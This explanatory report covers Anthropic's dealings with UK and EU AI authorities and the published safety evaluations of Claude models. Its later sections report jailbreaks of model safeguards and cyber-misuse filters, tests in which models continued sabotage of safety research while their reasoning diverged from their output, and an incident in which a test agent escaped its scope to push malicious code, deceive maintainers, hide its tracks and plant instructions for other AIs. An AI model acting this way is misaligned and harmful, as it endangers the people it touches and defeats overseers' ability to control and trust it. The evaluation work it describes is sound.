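# Anthropic's relations with the UK and EU authorities, from early model testing to the EU Code of Practice

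## Which UK and EU authorities deal with Anthropic, and what can each require?

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, in 2021. It develops Claude, a family of AI models that people use through a chat app and that businesses and governments build into their own software.

Two of Anthropic's own documents come up repeatedly in its dealings with governments. The published Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards Anthropic will apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic can revise this policy without asking any public authority. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

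In Britain, Anthropic deals with the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models. Until 2026 it also dealt with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed AISI. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises it, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has an advisory role. Of these bodies, only the AI Office can legally compel Anthropic to hand something over. AISI has tested Claude since 2024 but has always needed the company's consent.

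### AISI and the departments above it

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit. Leading AI companies agreed there that governments would test their models before release. *AI Safety Institute will make UK a 'global hub', Rishi Sunak says* (Landi, 2023) reported the deal the same day.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argues that the state should test AI models itself, because most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that made them and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge about weapons and threats that only governments hold. The institute would therefore run its own evaluations in four areas: capabilities that help people do serious harm, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and the risk that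 people lose control of a system.

In the same paper, ministers said the institute "is not a regulator". It would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release a model, and companies would share information with it voluntarily.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published before it changed its name, gives a scientific reason for the same restraint, which is that the science of testing is too young for anyone to certify a model. The paper also describes a pilot scheme with tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. A standard round adds manual work by experts and takes another week or two. The deepest round can take several weeks, because specialists spend long sessions trying to get dangerous help from the model, and researchers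 may also measure how much it helps human volunteers. AISI moves up a tier when the quicker tests produce worrying results. How much it can learn before release therefore depends largely on when a company hands over its model. AISI can ask for an earlier date but cannot insist on one.

By May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and tech companies. They had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, including Claude, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published research and worked with Britain's security agencies, but it had no power to keep any of those models off the market. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government would invest a further £120 million in the institute.

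The AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, renamed it at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributed the new name to a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start.

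That account is only partly right. In 2023 ministers had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the early testing priorities, so the institute did lose a subject. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, quoted a warning from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London, that a whole range of harms might now go unaddressed. Kyle answered that other DSIT programmes would deal with bias. Meyer also thought that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at the danger of AI escaping human control, but the record contradicts this. Ten days after the Munich announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the government could not afford to ignore this. The new name therefore changed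 little for Anthropic, because weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control all stayed within the institute's remit.

The press release about the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic. DSIT and the company signed a memorandum of understanding, which is a written statement of shared intentions with no legal force. The government's Sovereign AI unit, not AISI, produced the agreement. One group of DSIT officials therefore tested Claude for dangers while another looked for ways to use it in public services.

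The prime minister broke up DSIT in July 2026. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and the AI Security Institute (AISI). Science policy went to an enlarged business department, and telecoms and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. AISI now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office. The move brought it closer to the prime minister but gave it no new powers over developers.

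In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor action when public and company assessments of safety differ. They listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the British framework, and noted that American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction develop most of the strongest models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a new bill and a regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit deployment, though ministers can reject the proposal.

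The government has made a smaller move of its own. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then before the House of Lords. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected, in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, that the plans contained no new regulatory power and put no obligation on AI developers. A week later ministers tabled an amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

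Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted the clause much more broadly. She argued that if an energy company or a data centre uses a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith opposed the clause, so she had reason to stress its broadest meaning. If she is right, Britain would gain a power over Anthropic that it has never had. Ministers would hold that power, and its scope would depend on regulations they had not yet written.

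### The AI Act and the AI Office

The EU chose legislation from the outset. Its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, applies to any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. The Act therefore covers Anthropic, which sells there, and deals with the jurisdiction problem that troubled the British MPs.

The Act contains a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that firms can build into many products. Claude is one. A guide in the National Law Review sets out the duties in two tiers. Every provider of such a model must:

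- keep technical documentation;
- give information to the firms that build on the model;
- have a policy on copyright;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. These providers must evaluate their models, test them by attacking them, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyber-attack.

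The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and a supercomputer that did a billion billion a second would take almost four months to reach the threshold. The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact.

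Both tiers of duties have applied to Anthropic since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or fine the company for breaching them until 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices or hiring, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities in the member states enforce the rules for most other AI. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the Office also oversees systems that a provider builds on its own model, so it should supervise both Anthropic's Claude application and the model inside it. Firms that build on Claude can complain to the Office if they think Anthropic has broken the rules. The Act doesn't require general-purpose models to be approved before release, so Anthropic can release a new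 Claude in Europe without a permit, as it can in Britain. But once the rules apply, the AI Office can demand more from Anthropic than AISI can.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises and supports the member states on protecting networks and software. It does not enforce the AI Act and cannot order Anthropic to provide a model. Claude is still relevant to its work because the Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable of 2026, have such strong cyber capabilities that the company offers them only to selected users. ENISA needs Anthropic's agreement to use them.

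### Four kinds of tie, from the weakest to the strongest

| Tie | Authority | Legal force | If Anthropic stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access for testing | AISI | None | AISI cannot test the model before release; no penalty |
| Memorandum of understanding (2025) | DSIT, until its abolition | None | Joint work ends; no penalty |
| Code of Practice (2025) | AI Office | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are law | Anthropic must prove compliance by other means |
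| Statutory demand | European Commission, through the AI Office | Binding | Fines and, in serious cases, limits on the model in the EU |

Voluntary access has the weakest legal basis, but it gives officials the closest look at an unreleased model. If Anthropic withdrew it, AISI could still examine Claude after release, as any customer can, but its warnings would come after the public had the model. Withdrawal would also damage Anthropic's reputation and strengthen the argument of the MPs who want compulsory access. The arrangement can be interrupted even if Anthropic is willing to continue it. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported when AISI resumed its tests that October.

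The memorandum ranks a step higher only because both parties put their intentions in writing, and neither can sue the other for dropping them. The government also did not make itself dependent on Anthropic, since it announced on the same day that it would seek agreements with other leading AI companies.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary code on transparency, copyright and safety, but a company that leaves it remains under the Act. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted the Code as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would give them. Anthropic signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it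 meets its duties on transparency and copyright. If Anthropic left the Code, it would presumably have to find its own way to show that it met its duties in all three areas.

A provider has no such choice of method when a demand is statutory. The demand is usually a request for information, in which the Commission requires the provider to supply documents or answers about its compliance. A provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU. Anthropic could avoid future duties of this kind by no longer offering its models in Europe, but it would lose its European customers.

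## How did British testing of Claude before release begin in 2024?

The first known British test of an unreleased Claude model was of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched in June 2024. Ministers had been announcing such tests for a year by then. Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, reported Sunak's announcement that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give British researchers early access to their models. After the Bletchley summit, ministers spoke of the testing as settled. Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, told a committee of MPs about a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to the UK Parliament transcript. The government called the agreement "truly a game changer" in a Commons statement on 9 November (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

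Nobody published the text of the testing agreement. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

### The dispute of spring 2024

In spring 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had not given AISI the access that ministers had announced. According to a summary of the story in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model before deployment, but OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter described as the most powerful language model then open to the public, without giving AISI time to test it first. Asked for comment, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

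Clark did not explain the difficulty in the remark the newsletter quoted. People at other companies were more specific. Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. Others feared that testing could leak trade secrets or delay releases. The worry about delay had some basis, since even AISI's quickest round of tests could take up to two weeks.

UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, mentions tests on one frontier model before its deployment, and TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) later revealed that AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before launch. Otherwise, AISI tested publicly available models. In a set of these tests in April 2024, it found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, could work.

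It is harder to establish whether Anthropic had broken a promise. The Center for AI Safety at first concluded in its newsletter that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Readers then asked what the commitment had been. One suspected that Politico had misreported the story. Another reviewed the public evidence and decided that there had probably been a verbal agreement, because none of the companies denied it when reporters asked, and that the companies had broken its spirit. The Center then rewrote the newsletter's opening paragraph to set out the evidence more carefully. The second reader's view fits the record best. Anthropic had not done what ministers said it would do, but ministers had never shown anyone a written term that it had breached.

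MPs took up the matter within weeks. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May, called the reported problems with access "if accurate, a major concern". The committee thought that releasing models without the promised independent assessment would undermine AISI's mission and public trust in the technology. It wanted the government to confirm which models AISI had tested before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that it also wanted ministers to identify any developer that had refused access. Ministers had little means of putting pressure on developers other than publicity.

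The Ada Lovelace Institute said AISI could not get effective access to models because the arrangement was voluntary, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* also criticises the tests. Many evaluators told its researchers that current methods suited companies better than regulators or the public, because companies gave priority to performance and to safety problems that might damage their reputations.

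### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024

Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June, about three weeks after the MPs' report. The company's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, a short supplement to the Claude 3 model card, disclosed that AISI had tested a "near-final model" before deployment. AISI had then shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute under a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes. METR, a research organisation that studies how well AI systems can work on their own, had also made an initial exploration of the model.

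Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require a full round of safety tests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the model's "effective compute" had not reached the policy's threshold of fourfold growth. Effective compute measures the computation behind a model, adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic ran tests anyway, citing its voluntary commitments to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, all of which covered testing before major releases. It did not mention the Bletchley agreement, as one would expect if that agreement had never had definite terms.

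Anthropic rated the model level 2 on its own risk scale, meaning it saw no danger of catastrophic harm. It didn't publish any findings from AISI or disclose how long AISI had the model, which tests AISI ran or whether Anthropic changed anything as a result. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called the submission a rare move and understood it to be only the second AISI had received from any developer. AISI confirmed the test to Hersey and promised to publish some of its results eventually.

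### The joint evaluation of October and November 2024

Anthropic signed a testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and the US and UK institutes both tested the next Claude model before its release. This was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released under the same name on 22 October. The institutes published their findings on 19 November. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time the two had shared results of parallel tests on an unreleased model.

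US AISI's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, describes the testers as engineers, scientists and subject specialists on the two institutes' staff. Each institute ran its own tests, and both gave Anthropic their findings before the release. They had access to the model for "a limited period" and never published the number of days.

In their joint technical report, US AISI and UK AISI compared the upgraded model with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. UK AISI's published scores cover only the June Sonnet and GPT-4o. All three comparison models were already on the market, so the June Sonnet's scores are not the missing results of the June test.

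In most of the tests, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. The testers' program gave the model a task and a list of tools, and the model proposed a step. The program carried out the step in an isolated computing environment and returned the output, and this cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of turns. Before the real tests, staff tried the model on practice tasks, read the logs and corrected faults in their own prompts and tools that might have lowered its performance. They had tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnet models, so any lead those models had over OpenAI's may come partly from that tuning.

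Only the US institute published results on biology. It used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from five sections of LAB-Bench, a public benchmark on practical laboratory research. The questions covered DNA and protein sequences, complex cloning procedures, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in research papers. The benchmark's creators had already tested human experts on them. For the sequence and cloning questions, where the experts had been able to use outside tools, the US institute gave the models a programming environment with biology software.

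The upgraded Claude did significantly worse than the experts on cloning, protocols and figures, and about as well on tables. With tools, it did slightly better than them on sequences. The tools made a clear difference to the sequence scores but not to the cloning scores, which were based on only 33 questions. None of the questions tested knowledge of biological weapons. AISI withheld its own biology findings and gave no reason. One of the government's main arguments for testing models itself was that it had secret knowledge about weapons. Biology was therefore a domain where AISI should have had most to add, but outsiders could not judge its work there.

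Both institutes tested cyber capabilities with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. Of AISI's 47 challenges, 15 came from a public student competition. AISI staff and outside specialists wrote the other 32 privately, partly to make the answers less likely to appear in a model's training data. Experts graded the challenges by the skill a person would need. An "apprentice", for example, has one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity.

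AISI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. At the apprentice level the upgraded model solved 36% and the June version 29%, but there were only 14 challenges at this level, so the upgraded model solved only one more, five against four. It failed every network challenge above the level of a technically minded beginner. AISI's testers also worked alongside it on three challenges that it had failed alone, giving hints or correcting its course. It found some of the weaknesses and drew up a correct plan for one challenge, but it could not complete any of the attacks.

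The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions, and also allowed ten attempts at each. The upgraded model solved 32.5% of them, one challenge fewer than the best comparison model, which solved 35%. None of the four models solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

To test software and AI development, the US institute gave each model five attempts at each of nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public set of exercises in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning system. In one task, the agent trains a program to recognise sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on a simple starting solution, and 100% generally meant matching the best human entry. The upgraded Claude averaged 57%. The institute reported the June version's average as 48% in its summary and 46% in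 its detailed results, and did not consider the gain statistically significant.

AISI used 14 groups of tasks, just over half of which it had adapted from METR. In some, the model had to repair faulty servers or write small programs. In others, it had to find information or work out which business activities would make a profit. The tasks took experts from a few minutes to many hours. The largest improvement over the June version was in general reasoning, from 29% to 47%. AISI warned that it had not run some tasks the planned number of times, and that it might have counted some technical breakdowns as failures by the model.

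| Test | Institute | Tasks | Upgraded Sonnet | June Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, beginner level (solved within ten attempts) | UK | 29 | 90% | 82% | 52% | not reported |
| Cyber, apprentice level (solved within ten attempts) | UK | 14 | 36% | 29% | 0% | not reported |
| Cybench (average success per attempt) | US | 40 | 26.5% | 25.3% | 19.0% | 25.8% |
| Improving machine-learning systems (average score) | US | 9 | 57% | 46% | 23% | not reported |
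| Software engineering (success rate) | UK | 6 groups | 66% | 64% | 48% | not reported |
| Machine learning (success rate) | UK | 2 groups | 5% | 0% | 0% | not reported |
| General reasoning (success rate) | UK | 6 groups | 47% | 29% | 35% | not reported |

**Safeguards.** The testers sent the model requests it should refuse and tried to get round the refusals. The US institute used mostly public jailbreaks, which worked in most cases. AISI used public and private ones, found that it too could routinely get past the safeguards, and judged that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes said other companies' models had the same weakness. They had tested only the protections built into the system, and a developer has other ways to prevent misuse, so the results could not show how dangerous the model was overall.

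The institutes called all their findings preliminary and warned against treating them as a judgement on whether the model was safe or fit for release. Most of the gains over the June version were small, and several were within the margin of error. Still, the evaluation was far more useful to the public than the June test, because other researchers could examine its methods and repeat the parts that used public questions.

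### How deep was the access?

Another complaint had followed the June launch, in an Effective Altruism Forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The writer suspected that AISI had received only "maximally shallow access". That would mean sending prompts to the finished model and reading its answers, much as a customer does. A tester who sees a refusal this way may learn little about what the model could do without its safeguards. Users have far more time and, later, better techniques, so they may eventually draw out dangerous abilities that the tester missed.

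The post gave two reasons for the suspicion. Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access if it had granted any, and its model card described the methods it used to get answers without refusals as "internal research techniques", which suggested that outsiders did not have them. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

Both reasons rest on what Anthropic left out of a short document, and a company can leave things out for many reasons. The complaint was plausible but unproven. The standard behind it was reasonable, though, because AISI wanted much the same things. The AI Security Institute listed them in its early lessons from testing:

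- a "helpful-only" version of the model, which its developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests;
- the ability to switch safeguards on and off;
- access to fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples;
- regular technical discussions with the company's own testers;
- enough time to test, check the results and report back before release.

An appendix to the November report on the upgraded model shows that the US institute had a helpful-only version that Anthropic had not made public, so its access went beyond a customer's. The institute reported using this version only to score answers to harmful requests automatically, because an ordinary model might have refused to read them. Nothing in the report suggests that either institute ran its capability tests on the helpful-only version, or that AISI had access to it.

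AISI could also reach abilities behind the safeguards by jailbreaking the model. It found that one of its jailbreaks caused almost no loss in performance on hard science questions. That weakens the complaint somewhat, since a tester who can get past refusals depends less on the developer to remove them. But jailbreaking is at best a partial substitute for the developer's help, because a jailbreak that works on one kind of request may fail on another.

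The institutes largely agreed with their critic about the limited time for testing. They wrote that more time and resources would have supported firmer conclusions, and they expected users to find further ways to improve the model's performance and get round its safeguards. They therefore planned more extensive tests after release. Their report does not mention being able to fine-tune the model or turn off its safeguards.

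## What have later British tests of Claude covered and found?

Between 2025 and August 2026, AISI tested how well Claude models could attack computer networks, how easily users could bypass the filters against such misuse, and how the models behaved when working with little supervision. Far more of this work became public than after the first test in June 2024. By 2026 Anthropic was publishing pages of AISI's conclusions in the institute's own words, including some unfavourable to its models.

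Four documents from 2026 contain detailed results: AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May), Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June), and AISI's *Incident Report* (August).

| Claude model | Date of test | Before or after release | Subject | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
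| Sonnet 3.7 | Not given | Not given | Simulated network attack | AISI, in a chart |
| Opus 4 | Not given | Not given | Single hacking challenges | AISI, in a chart |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | Not given | Simulated network attack; length of cyber tasks | AISI, in a chart and an estimate |
| Opus 4.5 | Not given | Not given | Simulated network attack | AISI, in a chart |
| Opus 4.6 | Not given | Not given | Simulated network attack | AISI, with an average score |
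| Mythos Preview | By April 2026 | Before | Single hacking challenges; two simulated attacks | AISI, in a post |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | By May 2026 | After the first version's launch | Two simulated attacks | AISI, in a post |
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | By June 2026 | On the release versions | Behaviour during AI safety research | Anthropic, as comparisons for Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5 | By June 2026 | Before | Cyber-attacks; behaviour; ease of monitoring | Anthropic, in AISI's words |
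| Fable 5 | June 2026 | Before, and still under way at release | Filters against cyber misuse | Anthropic, as interim findings |
| Mythos 5 | 25–28 July 2026 | After | Cyber-attacks, with live internet access | AISI, in an incident report |

AISI has probably done more than this. It wrote that it "reran" its tests on the release versions of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which implies that it had tested earlier versions. Anthropic also thanked AISI and its American counterpart, by then renamed CAISI, for work that had "materially improved the security of our systems", though it was referring to safeguards in general. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without letting AISI test it first, which interrupted the run of pre-release tests.

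### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI has measured the hacking skills of AI models since 2023 and has had to keep making its tests harder. No model could complete its expert-level capture-the-flag challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. But each challenge tests one skill in isolation, while taking over a company's network requires linking dozens of steps across many machines.

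AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses common in real ones, such as outdated software and reused passwords. In a range called "The Last Ones", the agent starts with access to a small corporate network. It has to explore the network, find a weakness, use it to reach another machine, and continue until it controls the whole network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours.

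In April 2026 AISI reported on ten attempts by Mythos Preview, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). It was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of the attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. The seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, so most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the attempts it finished.

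The test conditions mostly favoured the attacker. AISI had given the model a way into the network and told it to attack, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least take over small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The token limit, however, was a disadvantage for the attacker, because the model was still making progress when it reached the limit. An attacker willing to pay for more computation could therefore expect better results.

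Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model. In May AISI reported that this version had finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, the increase could be luck, but the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely. AISI pointed out that a model's capabilities can jump without a new release. The results of pre-release tests may therefore be out of date within weeks, and AISI will only find out if the developer supplies the later version.

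The May post also estimated how fast cyber capabilities were growing. AISI estimated how long a human expert would need for each of a separate set of smaller tasks, then worked out the length of task that a model could complete 80% of the time. For Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that this length was doubling every eight months among the best models, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months.

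Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both went well beyond that trend, but AISI could not say how far. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI set to keep the comparison with older models fair. Each of those six tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. None of the tasks was hard enough to show the model's limit. The expert times are also uncertain, because AISI had timed people on just over a third of the tasks and on few of the longest ones.

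### Mythos 5 before its release

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had extra filters against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. AISI had worked on both before the launch.

On cyber-attacks, AISI found Mythos 5 about as capable as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts but did not complete Cooling Tower, where it reached two of the seven milestones in the industrial part of the system. By then AISI had built a harder range, "Doing Life", which had antivirus software on every machine and some other basic defences, but still had nobody responding to the attack. No model had completed all 23 steps. The furthest any model had got was step 21, which Mythos 5 reached more consistently than the others, though Mythos Preview completed slightly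 more steps on average.

Anthropic found a bigger difference in one of its own tests, which required the models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 70.8%. These results are compatible with AISI's, since writing an attack on a single program is a different skill from working through a network. AISI also tested early versions of Mythos 5, which may have been weaker than the released version.

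Fable 5's filters screen for cyber misuse in two stages. A detector reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. Blocked requests usually go to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave AISI the final version of these filters and let AISI choose how to attack them.

Within a few hours, AISI had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting security flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack with software tools. It could not make the model complete long attacks reliably, and was still working on this when Fable 5 went on sale. AISI called the findings interim, described the testing window as "compressed", and warned against using the time it had needed to judge how strong the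 filters were compared with others.

Other testers had less success. By 5 June, a public contest had drawn about 100,000 attempts, of which only two had worked, both on simple tasks. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up most or all cyber tasks. But the contestants were attacking Opus 4.8, which had similar filters, and they could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or rewind a conversation after the filters blocked it. Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult and said it expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI's quick success with single questions fits poorly with that expectation. Its failure to obtain long attacks supports Anthropic to some extent, because those would be far more useful to a criminal than isolated answers.

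AISI also studied alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. It had Claude act as a research agent inside an AI company and tested whether Claude would sabotage AI safety research. In one version, Claude started the work itself. In another, AISI gave Claude a record in which it appeared to have already begun the sabotage, and observed whether it continued.

| Result | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 |
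|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly refused to help with safety research | 7.2% | 14.6% | 15.5% | 18.1% |
| Actively continued sabotage that appeared to have begun | 14% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Reasoning and output differed when it continued | 69% | 68% | 0% | 15% |
| Told real work from an artificial copy | 84% | 72% | 78% | 60% |

Mythos 5 never started sabotage itself, and it was more willing than the older models to help with safety research. AISI was worried by the 14% of cases in which it continued sabotage. Where the record of those cases included the model's private reasoning, that reasoning did not match what it showed the user about two-thirds of the time, which AISI treated as a sign of covert behaviour. The older models continued sabotage so rarely that their mismatch rates must be based on few cases.

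Anthropic did not consider the result "actively dangerous", because the test put actions into the model's history that the model had not chosen. AISI accepted that a model might never meet this situation in real use, but still thought the result noteworthy. For example, an agent could misread what a user wanted, drift into misconduct and then persist. A misbehaving agent might also spread its behaviour by passing its record to other agents. Neither side could say how often this would happen, so the figure is best read as evidence of a weakness rather than an estimate of real-world risk.

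A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. AISI used new methods to make its scenarios realistic, and Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test when it started the work itself. In the version with the inserted record, it did so 1.3% of the time. But when AISI showed it pairs of real and artificial data and asked which was which, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could therefore often tell the difference even if it didn't say so, and AISI said it could not be confident that good conduct in the test would carry over to real use.

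AISI and the organisation Meridian also ran Petri, an open-source program in which AI models put another model through invented scenarios and score its conduct. Petri covers a wider range of behaviour than AISI's sabotage test, but in less depth. Across 173 scenarios, Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best results among publicly accessible models on nearly every measure. The testers reported no major new concerns, but noticed that Mythos 5 took the initiative somewhat more readily than its predecessors.

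Monitorability is how easily a supervisor can detect misconduct from a model's written reasoning. AISI's work on it indicated that Mythos 5 was harder to monitor than recent Opus models. Anthropic agreed, but its own tests suggested that Mythos 5 was no harder to monitor than Mythos Preview.

AISI had much more access for these tests than a customer gets. It could read the model's full reasoning, and Anthropic gave it a private interface that showed the probabilities the model assigned to certain tokens. The 2024 complaint about shallow access no longer applied, but time was still short.

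### The tests with live internet access

AISI's most serious finding about a Claude model came from a routine test that went wrong. In late July 2026, after the release of Mythos 5, AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models on the two ranges for a total of 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked inside virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, but AISI gave them access to the open internet so they could download tools.

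On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

On 4 August, AISI published a review of all 122 runs. It identified 19 actions, in ten of the runs, that were outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

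In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent researched the open-source project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to accept its malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. It also sent people files and messages in the hope that they, or their AI coding assistants, would run its code. Elsewhere, it planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. It left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents reused the accounts and materials it left behind.

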